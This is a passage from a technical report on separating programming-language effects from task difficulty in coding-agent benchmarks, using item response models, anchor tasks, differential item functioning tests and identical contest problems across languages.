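| The whole of GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 to 0.743 | 0.912 |

These scores aren't comparable with the AUCs in Al-Haque and Johnson's study, which used a single agent. Here the pairs of results mix strong and weak agents, so the baseline can beat guessing from differences in agent ability alone. The features close 54% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle for new Verified tasks and 41% for new Pro tasks.

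On SWE-bench Verified, ratings of the issue alone gave an AUC of 0.786. Adding the repository raised it to 0.797, then adding the tests raised it to 0.833 and the gold patch to 0.845. The tests seem to matter a lot, which is a concern for adjustments based only on patch size and repository size. But each gain depends on the order in which the sources were added. Removing only the tests from the full set lowered the AUC by 0.008, so the gold patch and the other sources must contain much of the information in the tests.

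On a new benchmark, the AUC with task features falls to between 0.67 and 0.74. Some of this drop has little to do with predicting difficulty, since the baseline for Pro also falls, from 0.656 to 0.571. Ge and colleagues call their predictions for new benchmarks a coarse first estimate. Predictions for a language absent from the training data probably deserve no more trust, even if the tasks are otherwise familiar.

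A language comparison also requires the average predicted difficulty in each language to be accurate, which AUC doesn't measure. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so adding the same amount to every predicted difficulty in a new benchmark leaves it unchanged. Suppose a regression trained on Python ranks Rust tasks well but predicts difficulties that are all one unit too low. An agent with a predicted resolve rate of about 60% on typical Rust tasks would actually resolve about 36%, and an analyst would mistake the 24-point error for a language effect. To rule this out, researchers would have to check the average predicted difficulty in each new language as well as the ranking.

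The rating scales would need changes too. The instructions for SWE-bench Pro describe every task as a bug fix in a Python repository, although the benchmark covers several languages. One of the repository ratings is for the complexity of the implementation language, from 1 for pure Python to 4 for compiled languages such as C and C++. An adjustment that used this rating would count part of the language effect as difficulty.

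### Difficulty in hours and minutes

A difficulty scale is easier to interpret in human time. Liu and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model to results from five sources, including SWE-bench Verified and 170 tasks from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. METR's tasks come with human completion times, so the researchers could compare the two measures directly. They found a nearly straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time, with an *R*² of 0.81:

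$$\ln(\text{human time})=0.82\,\beta+\text{constant}$$

Each unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26, so a task two units harder than a 15-minute task takes about 77 minutes.

The fix-time labels are broad. The medium level, from 15 minutes to an hour, spans 1.7 units of difficulty. If tasks have a discrimination of 1, an agent with a 50% chance of solving a task at the quick end has only a 15% chance at the slow end.

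Liu and colleagues then predicted task times for SWE-bench Verified from agents' results and compared them with the annotators' time ranges. The median predicted time rose with each longer range, and the predictions matched the ranges better than estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did. The two models' estimates differed too little between short and long tasks. Predictions from plain success rates were too low.

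The *BRIDGE* predictions also look somewhat low overall. They center on roughly 4 to 15 minutes, whereas annotators put 61% of the tasks above 15 minutes. The annotators' labels are estimates too, so the comparison can't show which is more accurate. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges with recorded solving times, 92.3% of the predictions fell between half and twice the actual time, though the *R*² was only 0.45.

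Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, which links the two. None of METR's models attempted MLE-bench or GDPval, so those benchmarks connect to METR's time scale only indirectly, through newer models that also attempted SWE-bench Verified or Cybench. Shared models could link a set of Rust tasks to the scale in the same way. But if agents are worse at Rust than at Python, the predicted human times for the Rust tasks would be too long.

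The researchers also tested how missing results affect the estimates. Only 51% of the possible results existed. Removing half of these at random barely changed the ranking of tasks, which had a correlation of 0.97 with the original, and removing 70% left a correlation of 0.94. This suggests that the estimates tolerate scattered gaps, but the test doesn't address the gaps in *Multi-SWE-bench*, where the missing results follow the boundary between Python and the other languages.

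### Estimating a score from a tenth of the tasks

Linking sets of tasks requires new runs, and a run on SWE-bench Verified typically costs $350 to $500. Duan and colleagues tried to reduce the number of tasks needed. In their method, a language model summarizes trajectories, the step-by-step logs of what earlier agents did, including which files each agent explored and what it edited. The summaries help estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination. A new agent then attempts a tenth of the tasks, and its passes and failures are enough to estimate its score on the whole benchmark.

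Across four versions of SWE-bench, the estimated scores were off by 4.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 for the most accurate earlier method. The choice of tasks affected the error more than the logs did. Picking the most informative tasks without balancing easy and hard ones raised the average error to 17.6 points. Leaving the logs out of the task selection raised it to 5.4, and leaving them out of the ability estimate raised it to 6.8.

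For SWE-bench Pro, total scores estimated from a tenth of the benchmark (73 tasks) had an average error of 2.9 points. Splitting 73 tasks among several languages would leave too few in each for a useful comparison, and a subset that balances easy and hard tasks overall may not do so within each language. A study comparing languages would need to choose a separate subset for each.

Ge and colleagues reduce the amount of testing differently, by starting from an ability predicted from the agent's model and scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, this starting value was off by 0.79 units on average, about as accurate as an estimate from ten random tasks. The advantage disappeared after about 40 tasks. For a new language, the starting value would be based on results in other languages, so correcting it would take more tasks if the agent were unusually weak in the new one.

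### Public records that cover several languages

All of these methods need results for individual tasks, but leaderboards often publish only totals. The largest collection of task-level results is Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, which holds 92 million results from 270 benchmarks in many fields. A few of its records, and the SWE-bench Pro data that Ge, Duan and their colleagues used, could support a comparison of languages.

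| Record | Languages | Systems | Tasks | Link between languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-SWE-bench* | 8 | 82 | 2,078 | Doubtful, because the scaffolds for Python differ |
| SWE-bench Pro | Several | 14 | 730 | Good, because all models ran in one scaffold |
| SWE-PolyBench | Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript | 7 | 547 | Depends on how many systems attempted every language |
| SWE-bench Verified | Python | 134 | 500 | None by itself |

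SWE-bench Pro looks like the best starting point, although 14 systems are too few to estimate the difficulty of individual tasks precisely. Even if every system had a 50% chance of passing a task, the standard error of that task's difficulty would be 0.53. *Multi-SWE-bench* has more systems, but its records are incomplete, with only about 27 results per task, so the standard error is at least 0.38. Averaging over many tasks makes the estimate of a language's mean difficulty much more precise, but it can't make up for a missing link.

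The number of tasks matters little if too few agents attempted them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-rebench* record has 6,271 tasks but results from only one agent, so an item response model can't distinguish a hard task from a weak agent.

The Rasch model fits the Python records well. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted it to 80% of the SWE-bench Verified results and predicted the rest with an AUC of 0.941. For the lab's *DeepSWE* record, which covers longer tasks, the AUC was 0.845. The lower figure may not mean that the model describes those tasks less well, because results are easier to predict when a record includes very weak agents and very easy tasks, as SWE-bench Verified does.

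New runs of five agents, each in one scaffold, on all 2,078 tasks could add to the existing *Multi-SWE-bench* record the data needed to connect Python to the other seven languages. At SWE-bench Verified's cost per task, this would cost roughly $1,500 to $2,100 per agent, or about $7,000 to $10,000 in total. Running a well-chosen subset of tasks would cost less.

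## What a common difficulty scale can and cannot say about language

Suppose researchers made those runs and found the Go tasks 1.5 units harder than the Python tasks on average. The Go tasks might involve harder work, or agents might be worse at Go. In both cases agents fail more Go tasks, and an item response model counts the extra failures as difficulty.

### Why pass and fail records can't separate the two

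To keep the two explanations apart, write the difficulty of task *j* as a sum:

$$\beta_j = g_{L(j)} + r_j$$

Here the language term *g* is the extra difficulty of working in the task's language, set to zero for Python, and *r* is how hard the same job would be in Python. In the Rasch model, agent *i*'s log-odds of passing Go task *j* are then $\theta_i - g_{\text{Go}} - r_j$.

Now pick any number *c*. Add it to Go's language term and subtract it from the remaining difficulty of every Go task:

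$$\theta_i - (g_{\text{Go}} + c) - (r_j - c) = \theta_i - g_{\text{Go}} - r_j$$

The two changes cancel, and the Python tasks stay as they were. Every agent has the same chance of passing every task as before, so any set of results is equally probable under the old and new values. Adding agents or tasks can't distinguish the two sets of values, because their predictions for those are also the same. The proof also holds in the two-parameter model, because discrimination multiplies the whole expression.

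Suppose an agent has ability 1 and, for simplicity, every Python task has difficulty 0 and every Go task has difficulty 1.5. The agent then passes 73% of the Python tasks and 38% of the Go tasks. The table shows three explanations that fit these results equally well.

| Explanation | Go's language term | Remaining difficulty of the Go tasks | Success on the Go tasks | Success on the Python jobs if they were in Go | Surviving share |
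|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Go tasks are harder jobs | 0 | 1.5 | 38% | 73% | 0% |
| Some of each | 0.5 | 1.0 | 38% | 62% | 31% |
| The agent is worse at Go | 1.5 | 0 | 38% | 38% | 100% |

The answer can also fall outside this range. If the language term were 2 and the remaining difficulty were −0.5, the underlying work in the Go tasks would be easier, and the agent would fail them because they are in Go.

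Software can still produce a single answer if the analyst adds a constraint. A common constraint is that the remaining difficulties average zero within each language, which assigns the whole gap to language. Response data alone can't justify such a constraint, as Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of how psychologists check whether test questions work the same way for different groups.

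### Explaining difficulty with task properties

One way to add information is to predict difficulty from measured task properties. The Rasch model gives each task its own difficulty without explaining it, so Wilson and De Boeck call the model descriptive in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*. An explanatory model replaces those separate difficulties with the effects of a few task properties. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces this approach from Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973 to De Boeck and Wilson's general framework of 2004.

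A questionnaire on verbal aggression, for example, has 24 questions that combine four frustrating situations, three reactions (cursing, scolding and shouting) and two forms (wanting to react and actually reacting). Someone else is to blame in two of the situations, and the respondent is to blame in the other two. A Rasch model needs a separate difficulty for each of the 24 questions, while an explanatory model can use just five numbers: a baseline, one effect for who is to blame, two for the reactions and one for the form.

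For coding tasks, the model would be

$$\beta_j = g_{L(j)} + \sum_k \gamma_k x_{jk} + e_j$$

where each *x* is a covariate such as fix time or number of files, each *γ* is its effect, and *e* is the part of the task's difficulty that the covariates miss. Fischer's original model has no *e*, so tasks with the same covariates must be equally hard. That is implausible here, since some tasks with one-file patches of ten lines or less defeat every agent and others defeat none. De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011), in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*, include a version with the error term, which analysts can fit as a mixed logistic regression.

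Suppose hard tasks are 2 units harder than other tasks within each language, and 20% of the Python tasks and 60% of the Go tasks are hard. The difference in task mix then accounts for 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units of the 1.5-unit gap in average difficulty. The remaining 0.7 is Go's language term, so the surviving share is 0.7 / 1.5, or 47%. Because average difficulties add exactly, this calculation avoids the noncollapsibility that distorts log-odds derived from overall resolve rates.

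The estimate of 0.7 also assumes that tasks with the same covariates have the same average *e* in both languages. As in the earlier proof, adding *c* to Go's term and subtracting it from the *e* of every Go task changes no prediction, so the model fixes the language term by assuming that *e* averages zero. If stricter tests make every Go task 0.4 units harder, the true language term is 0.3 and the surviving share is 20%, but the model's estimate is still 0.7.

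Ordinary regression on patch size and fix time relies on the same assumption. The explanatory model has the advantage of combining results from many agents, even if they attempted different tasks. As *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains, Fischer's model also has far fewer parameters than one with a separate difficulty for every item. However, it gives each test-taker a single ability, so it can't describe an agent that is strong in Python and weak in Go.

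Ge and colleagues predicted coding tasks' difficulties with a regression that is close to this model but has no language term. An analyst who added one would have to exempt it from the penalty on large weights, which would otherwise shrink it toward zero. Even then, the regression could attribute part of the language effect to their embeddings, because a numerical summary of a Go patch also identifies it as Go.

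### Anchor tasks

An anchor task exists in both languages and has the same remaining difficulty in each by construction. A single valid anchor is enough to rule out every shift except *c* = 0, because subtracting *c* from the Go version alone would make the two remaining difficulties unequal. The language term is then the difference between the anchor's two measured difficulties:

$$g_{\text{Go}} = \beta_{\text{anchor, Go}} - \beta_{\text{anchor, Python}}$$

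If a set of anchor tasks averages 0.2 in Python and 0.8 in Go, the language term is 0.6, or 40% of the 1.5-unit gap. The other 0.9 comes from harder Go tasks.

An anchor is valid only if both versions require the same behavior, describe it equally clearly and have tests that accept the same range of solutions. The agent also needs the same scaffold and an equally reliable environment in each language. Memory can also make an anchor invalid, because if the Python version has been on the web for years and the Go version is new, the agent may remember only the Python answer.

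Two versions of a task can have equal remaining difficulty even if one takes more work. Suppose Python has a built-in function for part of the job and Go doesn't. If a team wants to know how an agent would do on the same job in Go, the extra work is part of the language effect, and rewriting the problem to avoid the function would remove something the team wants to measure.

Choosing anchors by their results defeats their purpose. If an analyst keeps only the problems that agents solve equally often in both languages, the estimated language term will be zero even if language does affect how often agents succeed.

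Even valid anchors measure the penalty only on those tasks. Applying it to the other Go tasks assumes, for example, that Go adds as much difficulty to a bug in a large repository as to a short puzzle. Some tasks, such as the memory-management bug in Redis, can't serve as anchors.

### What one agent loses compared with another

Without covariates or anchors, the records can still answer a narrower question: does one agent lose more than another when moving from Python to Go? To ask it, give each agent its own Go penalty:

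$$\text{log-odds of passing a Go task} = \theta_i - r_j - g_{i,\text{Go}}$$

Every Python penalty is set to zero, so *θ* is the agent's ability in Python. De Boeck and colleagues call this kind of predictor a person-by-item covariate because it depends on both the test-taker and the question.

The penalties themselves remain unknown, since adding *c* to all of them and subtracting it from every Go task's remaining difficulty changes nothing. But the difference between two agents' penalties doesn't depend on *c*:

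$$(g_{A,\text{Go}} + c) - (g_{B,\text{Go}} + c) = g_{A,\text{Go}} - g_{B,\text{Go}}$$

Suppose agent A passes 73% of the Python tasks and 38% of the Go tasks, a drop in log-odds from 1.0 to −0.5. Agent B passes 82% and 62%, a drop from 1.5 to 0.5. Agent A's drop is 0.5 larger, however hard the Go tasks are. But an analyst can't tell from these results whether the agents' penalties for working in Go are 0.5 and 0, with the Go tasks 1.0 harder, or 1.5 and 1.0, with the two sets of tasks equally hard. With many agents, an analyst can estimate how widely the penalties vary, but not their average.

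Mild assumptions can narrow the range. If no agent finds a job easier in Go than in Python, agent B's penalty is at least zero and agent A's is at least 0.5. If the Go jobs, language aside, are also no easier than the Python ones, agent A's penalty is at most its full drop of 1.5, so language accounts for between a third and all of that drop. Under the first assumption, the smallest drop of any agent limits how much harder the Go jobs can be, so adding an agent that barely drops would narrow the range considerably.

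GPT 5.5 may be such an agent, since it did equally well on the Python and SWE-bench Multilingual tasks. If no job is easier for it outside Python, the Multilingual tasks can't be harder jobs on average than the Python ones. Claude Opus 4.7's drop of 0.35 units on the same tasks would then be entirely a language penalty. But both models' drops have wide margins of error, so this is only an illustration.

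Differences between two agents are also uncertain. Relative to Python, GPT 5.5 had a 13.5-point advantage over Claude Opus 4.7 in C and C++, which is 0.78 units in log-odds. The 95% margin of error is about ±1.4 if the four resolve rates are independent, but it is probably smaller because both models attempted the same tasks.

Both agents should also run in the same scaffold. Otherwise, the difference between them will include the effect of the scaffolds, which was about 2 units for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TypeScript.

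### Differential item functioning, with agents as the groups

Psychologists have a related idea for individual questions. A question shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal overall ability. Its absence is called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give a formal definition, which for pass or fail results is

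$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{ability}, \text{group}) = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{ability})$$

Sühr and colleagues treat comparisons between populations, including groups of AI models, as valid only if members with the same ability have the same chance of passing a task, whichever group they belong to. For coding agents, the groups could be models from two developers.

The Mantel-Haenszel test checks one task at a time. It sorts agents into bands of similar ability, compares the groups' odds of passing within each band, and combines the results:

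$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_s P_{A,s}\,F_{B,s}/N_s}{\sum_s F_{A,s}\,P_{B,s}/N_s}$$

*P* and *F* are the numbers of agents in each group that passed and failed the task, and *N* is the total number of agents in band *s*. A result of 1 means the task is equally hard for both groups. The table shows invented results for one Go task.

| Band | Group A passed | Group A failed | Group B passed | Group B failed |
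|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agents | 4 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Stronger agents | 9 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{4 \times 9/20 + 9 \times 4/20}{4 \times 3/20 + 3 \times 4/20} = \frac{3.6}{1.2} = 3$$

At equal ability, group A's odds of passing are three times group B's, so the task is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 units harder for group B. If the agents were not separated into ability bands, the ratio would be 3.4, because group A also has more of the stronger agents.

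Now suppose Go lowers every agent's log-odds of passing by 1. This multiplies both groups' odds by 0.37, so the ratio between them stays at 3. If the task had been equally hard for both groups, the ratio would have stayed at 1. A penalty that all agents share can therefore be very large without producing any differential item functioning. The test can detect a difficulty with Go only if that difficulty affects one group more than the other.

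Stewart, Botter and colleagues applied this test to AI models in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), though on a safety benchmark. They used the results of 81 models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. To decide which ratios were too large to be due to chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no differential functioning and recorded the most extreme ratio in each.

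Two groups of models can have very different overall scores without the test flagging any prompts. In their comparison of closed and openly released models, the closed models passed 77.6% of the prompts and the open ones 50.7%, yet the test flagged none. It flagged 13 when they compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, even though those two groups had similar average scores. Models from one developer share training methods, so their results aren't independent, which may have inflated the number of flags.

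HarmBench has direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on a separate ability for each kind, only one of these flags remained. A single score may have combined different behaviors, but matching on narrower abilities could also have hidden real differences between the developers.

The same choice arises with programming languages. If one developer's agents are weak at Go, matching agents on their Python results will reveal it, but matching them on their Go results will hide it, because each agent will be compared with others that are equally weak at Go. Wallin and Huang describe a method called SIBTEST that can compare groups on a bundle of questions at once. An analyst could match agents on Python and test all the Go tasks together, which would be more sensitive to a small but widespread difference than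 42 separate tests.

Comparing groups of agents also requires some tasks that are equally hard for both. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves this by showing that a shift in one group's average ability cancels a shift in the difficulty of every question. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five questions are equally hard for both groups, and the other two are 0.6 and 0.8 units easier for group B. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the 0.8-unit question is equally hard for both, group B's estimated ability rises by 0.8 units and the first three questions appear 0.8 units harder for it, but the model's predictions stay the same.

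When nobody knows which questions are neutral, Chen and colleagues choose the shift that minimizes the total size of the differences. If all questions have equal discrimination, this sets the median difference to zero, and it gives the right answer when more than half the questions are neutral. It recovers the true values in the five-question example.

That assumption is risky when most of a benchmark's tasks are in the affected languages. About three quarters of the tasks in *Multi-SWE-bench* are in languages other than Python. If one group of agents were 0.6 units worse on all the non-Python tasks, the median would make those tasks look neutral and the group look unusually good at Python. The 0.6-unit difference between Python and the other languages would be correct, but the analyst could easily misjudge its cause.

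### Evidence from translated benchmarks

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether questions keep their difficulty when translated from English into other human languages. They ran 102 language models on 250 school math problems in 11 languages, and 103 on 400 multiple-choice questions in seven. All the language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. They fitted item response models separately to each language and, for the multiple-choice questions, also to each of six subject areas.

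They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every language ranks the questions identically and near 0 if the rankings agree only by chance. Under the Rasch model, *W* for difficulty was 0.54 on the math problems and between 0.51 and 0.66 on the multiple-choice subjects. The math figure corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.50 across pairs of languages. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

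Discrimination was much less stable. Its average correlation between languages was about 0.10, whereas estimates from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.61 within a single language. The disagreement between languages is therefore mostly real rather than noise in the estimates. This is another reason to compare languages with the Rasch model, which doesn't need a separate discrimination for each question.

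Dhar and colleagues then looked for questions whose difficulty had shifted relative to English. They used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors to line up each pair of scales, and tested the rest. On average, 48.3% of the tested math problems and 31.8% of the tested multiple-choice questions had shifted significantly. The average shift was 1.14 units in math and 1.50 in the multiple-choice set. Counting the 63 math anchors as unshifted would lower the math rate to 36% of all problems.

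The researchers conclude that the instability is a property of particular questions and not of a language as a whole, but their test can't support the second part of that conclusion. If translation into Telugu made every question 2 units harder, the questions' ranks wouldn't change. The anchors would also shift by 2 units, so aligning the scales would remove the shift before the test began. The study shows that translation affects questions unevenly, but it doesn't establish how much harder translation makes them overall.

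It also shows that similar rankings don't guarantee similar difficulties. Science and medical questions kept their ranks better than questions in other subjects, with a *W* of 0.65 versus 0.56. Yet science, technology and math questions had the highest rate of significant shifts in difficulty, at 45.1%, and humanities questions had the lowest, at 23.5%. This may be because the science questions vary more in difficulty, so one can shift a long way without overtaking many others.

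These results apply only loosely to programming languages. Translating a math problem changes the words the model reads, whereas moving a coding task from Python to Go changes the code it has to read and write, and the issue text can stay in English. The models were also small, and they answered single questions without a scaffold or a repository.

The uneven shifts still matter for designing anchor tasks, because a handful of translated problems would be too few if programming languages affected problems as unevenly. The shifts averaged 1.14 units in absolute size, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 if they are roughly normal. With that spread, 25 anchor pairs would estimate a language term to within about ±0.6 units, nearly the size of the 0.6-unit term in the earlier example. A margin of ±0.2 would take about 200 pairs, though fewer might be enough because some of the measured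 spread is estimation error.

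## Adjusted gaps checked against the same problems in several languages

Programming contests offer a large supply of tasks that an agent can solve in any language. A contest problem describes what a program should read and print, so the same tests can check solutions in every language. Giving an agent identical problems in Python and C++ holds difficulty fixed. The analyst doesn't need patch lengths, fix-time labels or matching, because every problem serves as an anchor task.

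Results on the same contest problems in several languages provide a check on adjusted gaps from tasks that differ between languages. Suppose an agent still scores 30 points lower in C++ than in another language after adjustment on repository tasks, but does equally well in both on identical contest problems. Weak knowledge of C++ is then unlikely to explain the 30 points. The gap probably comes from differences in difficulty that the adjustment missed, from the scaffold, or from features of C++ repositories that contest problems lack.

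### One hundred problems in four languages

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models the same 100 problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, a functional language with relatively little public code. They drew the problems at random from the 499 LiveCodeBench problems that aren't tied to Python. All 2,000 runs used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The agent could see all the tests for a problem, typically about 22, and had a script to run them. It could revise its program for up to 40 turns or ten minutes.

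The table shows how often a run produced a program that passed every test, even if the agent later changed it.

| Model | Python (%) | Java (%) | Rust (%) | OCaml (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 84 | 82 | 86 | 62 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 84 | 79 | 84 | 77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 96 | 96 | 95 |

Gemma's rate is 22 points lower in OCaml than in Python, with a margin of error of 8 to 12 points depending on how much its failures in the two languages overlap. Every other rate is within 7 points of the same model's Python rate, a difference that chance could produce with 100 problems.

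Only 75 of GLM's 100 Python runs contain a passing program, so its 100% pass rate in Python apparently leaves out runs that timed out before producing any output. Between 23 and 26 of its runs timed out in each language, so the comparison between languages should still hold.

Cost differed much more than success. For each model, Wu and colleagues fitted a mixed model to the number of tokens the agent produced on problem *j* in language *L*:

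$$\ln(\text{tokens}_{jL}) = \alpha + \beta_L + u_j + \varepsilon_{jL}$$

Here *β* is the language effect, set to zero for Python, *u* is a random intercept for the problem, and *ε* is everything else, including luck. Because the model uses logarithms, $e^{\beta_L}$ is the cost in that language as a multiple of the cost in Python. Every problem appears in all four languages, so a problem intercept is easy to separate from the language effect, unlike a repository intercept.

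| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.85 (0.70–1.04) | 1.07 (0.88–1.31) | 1.44 (1.18–1.75) | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.21 (1.03–1.42) | 1.20 (1.02–1.41) | 1.69 (1.44–1.98) | 0.89 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 (1.09–1.65) | 1.57 (1.28–1.93) | 1.54 (1.25–1.88) | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 (1.18–1.43) | 1.36 (1.24–1.49) | 1.30 (1.19–1.43) | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 (1.08–1.28) | 1.16 (1.07–1.26) | 1.28 (1.18–1.39) | 0.97 |

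OCaml cost every model 28% to 69% more than Python. Java and Rust cost four of the models 16% to 57% more but made no clear difference for Gemma.

The problem being solved accounts for between 73% and 97% of the variance left after adjusting for language. With Sonnet's correlation of 0.97, using a different random set of 100 problems in each language, instead of the same set, would have made the margin of error 5.8 times as wide. The interval around its OCaml ratio of 1.28 would have run from 0.8 to 2.1, and restoring the original precision would have taken 33 times as many problems.

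The size of the penalty also depends on whether the analyst uses the median or the mean. Qwen's median token use was three times as high in OCaml as in Python, but its mean was only 12% higher, because the hardest problems dominate the mean and use many tokens in every language. Sonnet's mean was slightly lower in OCaml than in Python. A team paying for a whole workload might notice little difference, even though a typical problem costs more in OCaml.

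### How a cost penalty becomes a failure

Most of the extra tokens in OCaml come from repairing errors, not from writing longer programs. For the three openly available models, the median OCaml solution is 272 tokens, about the same as in Java, and makes up only 4.5% of a typical run's output. When Gemma was stuck in OCaml, 92% of its failed programs didn't compile. On one problem it made no progress 14 times, repeating earlier attempts word for word, before it fixed a type error and the same algorithm passed. GPT-5.5 avoided the difficulty on 27% of the OCaml problems by working out its approach in Python first.

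An agent with enough time can absorb these repairs and still succeed. With a tight limit, the same repairs cause failures. Suppose an agent succeeds whenever a problem needs no more tokens than its budget *B*, and the logarithm of the tokens needed is normally distributed. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln B - \mu - \ln k}{s}\right)$$

where *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the log tokens needed in Python, *k* is the language's cost ratio, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses a median need of 3,000 tokens in Python, an *s* of 1.2 and Qwen's OCaml ratio of 1.69.

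| Token budget | Success in Python (%) | Success in OCaml (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 6,000 | 72 | 56 | 16 |
| 20,000 | 94 | 87 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 0.5 |

The agent's skill and the problems are the same in every row, so the benchmark's budget alone determines whether the language gap looks large or negligible.

Wu and colleagues saw the start of this effect. Gemma reached the 40-turn limit on 22 OCaml problems and Qwen on 11, but neither reached it in any other language. More turns might have let some of those runs succeed, though probably not those repeating the same code. The limit also cut off the most expensive runs, so the OCaml ratios for these two models are probably too low.

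Repository benchmarks have limits too, such as the $2 per task in *OmniCode*, and adjusting for patch size doesn't correct for failures that a limit causes. Analysts can check for this by counting the failed runs in each language that ended at a limit. Repeated attempts also help. On *Longtail-SWE*, the best score rose from 81.5% with one attempt to 89.1% with three.

Results are similar when agents build larger programs from scratch. For *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (March 2026), Endoh had Claude Opus 4.6 build a small version of Git in 13 languages, 20 times each, and then extend it. Only three of 600 runs failed, including those with added type checkers for Python and Ruby. The average cost ranged from $0.36 in Ruby to $0.74 in C and Haskell, and was $0.84 in Ruby with a type checker. Part of the difference came from starting a new project, which requires configuration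 files in some languages. OCaml took about two and a half times as long as Python for the first version but only 13% longer for the extension. However, all 20 runs in each language used the same specification, so they provide little evidence of how costs would vary across tasks.

In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026), agents wrote chess programs in 17 languages and produced at least one working program in each. A typical program cost an estimated $2 to $30 in mainstream languages and $60 to $480 in harder ones. The programs that played best were all written in mainstream compiled languages. A pass-or-fail test would not have shown these differences in cost and playing strength. Acher and Jézéquel caution against ranking the languages by these results, because features, budgets and the models' familiarity with each language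 also varied.

### One attempt and hidden tests

Language makes a larger difference to success when models can't run and repair their code. *Multi-LCB* tested 24 model configurations on contest problems in 12 languages, with one program per attempt and hidden tests. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 64.4% in Python and 2.8% in Rust. The problems were identical, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the 62-point gap. Stronger models were more consistent across languages. GPT-OSS-120B stayed within about 5 points of its Python score in nine of the other 11 languages, but scored 14 points lower in C# and 17 lower in Scala.

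*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) tested models in less common languages on the 499 problems that Wu and colleagues later sampled. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 6% of them in OCaml with one attempt and no extended reasoning. In Wu and colleagues' 2026 experiment, Sonnet 4.6 solved 95% of its sample in OCaml. The newer model was stronger, but it could also reason at length, see the tests and correct its mistakes, so the two scores don't show how much each change contributed.

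*Agnostics* also provides more direct evidence that unfamiliarity with a language causes failures. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 3 4B, separately in each language by rewarding programs that passed tests on other contest problems. Its score rose from 0% to 15% in Fortran and from 1% to 7% in OCaml. General practice at contest problems could explain some of the gain, but the errors changed in a way that suggests better knowledge of the language. In OCaml, the share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because they are easier to see once the other errors are gone.

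### Matched questions with pass or fail results

Success is a yes-or-no outcome, so it needs a logistic model instead of the linear one that suits token counts. *BIRD-Persona* (Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026) fitted a logistic model to answers to 1,516 questions about databases. Nine language models answered each question in SQL, the standard database language, and in pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Each question came in three wordings and with three descriptions of the database, so every model gave nine answers per question in each language. These answers aren't independent, because a hard question tends to be hard in any wording.

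For question *q* about database *d*, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta P + \boldsymbol{\gamma}\cdot\mathbf{x} + P\,(\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{x}) + u_q + v_q P + w_d$$

where *P* is 1 for pandas and 0 for SQL, and **x** describes the wording, the complexity of the query and the database description. The *δ* terms let the pandas penalty depend on these properties. The random intercepts *u* and *w* make some questions and databases harder in both languages. The random slope *v* lets the pandas penalty be larger on some questions than on others. A study of coding agents could use the same structure with Go and Python in place of pandas and SQL. It would need several runs per problem in each language, since a single run can't distinguish a problem that is unusually hard in Go from bad luck.

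Eight of the nine models scored higher in SQL than in pandas, by 3 to 21 points. Qwen3-Coder-30B had the largest gap, with 68.8% in SQL and 47.7% in pandas. The difference is 0.88 in log-odds, but the model's pandas coefficient is −2.25, about two and a half times as large, which would give a surviving share of about 255%. The questions are the same in both languages, so confounding by question difficulty can't explain the increase. Most of it is probably due to the noncollapsibility of log-odds.

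Hill and colleagues found that rewording the questions changed the gap between the languages, even though the intended answers stayed the same. SQL led by 7 points when the questions used everyday business terms and by 12 when they named the exact tables and columns. The precise wording helped in both languages but helped SQL more. Using the same questions for both languages therefore doesn't guarantee a consistent gap, because a prompt can suit one language better than the other.

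### What contest problems leave out

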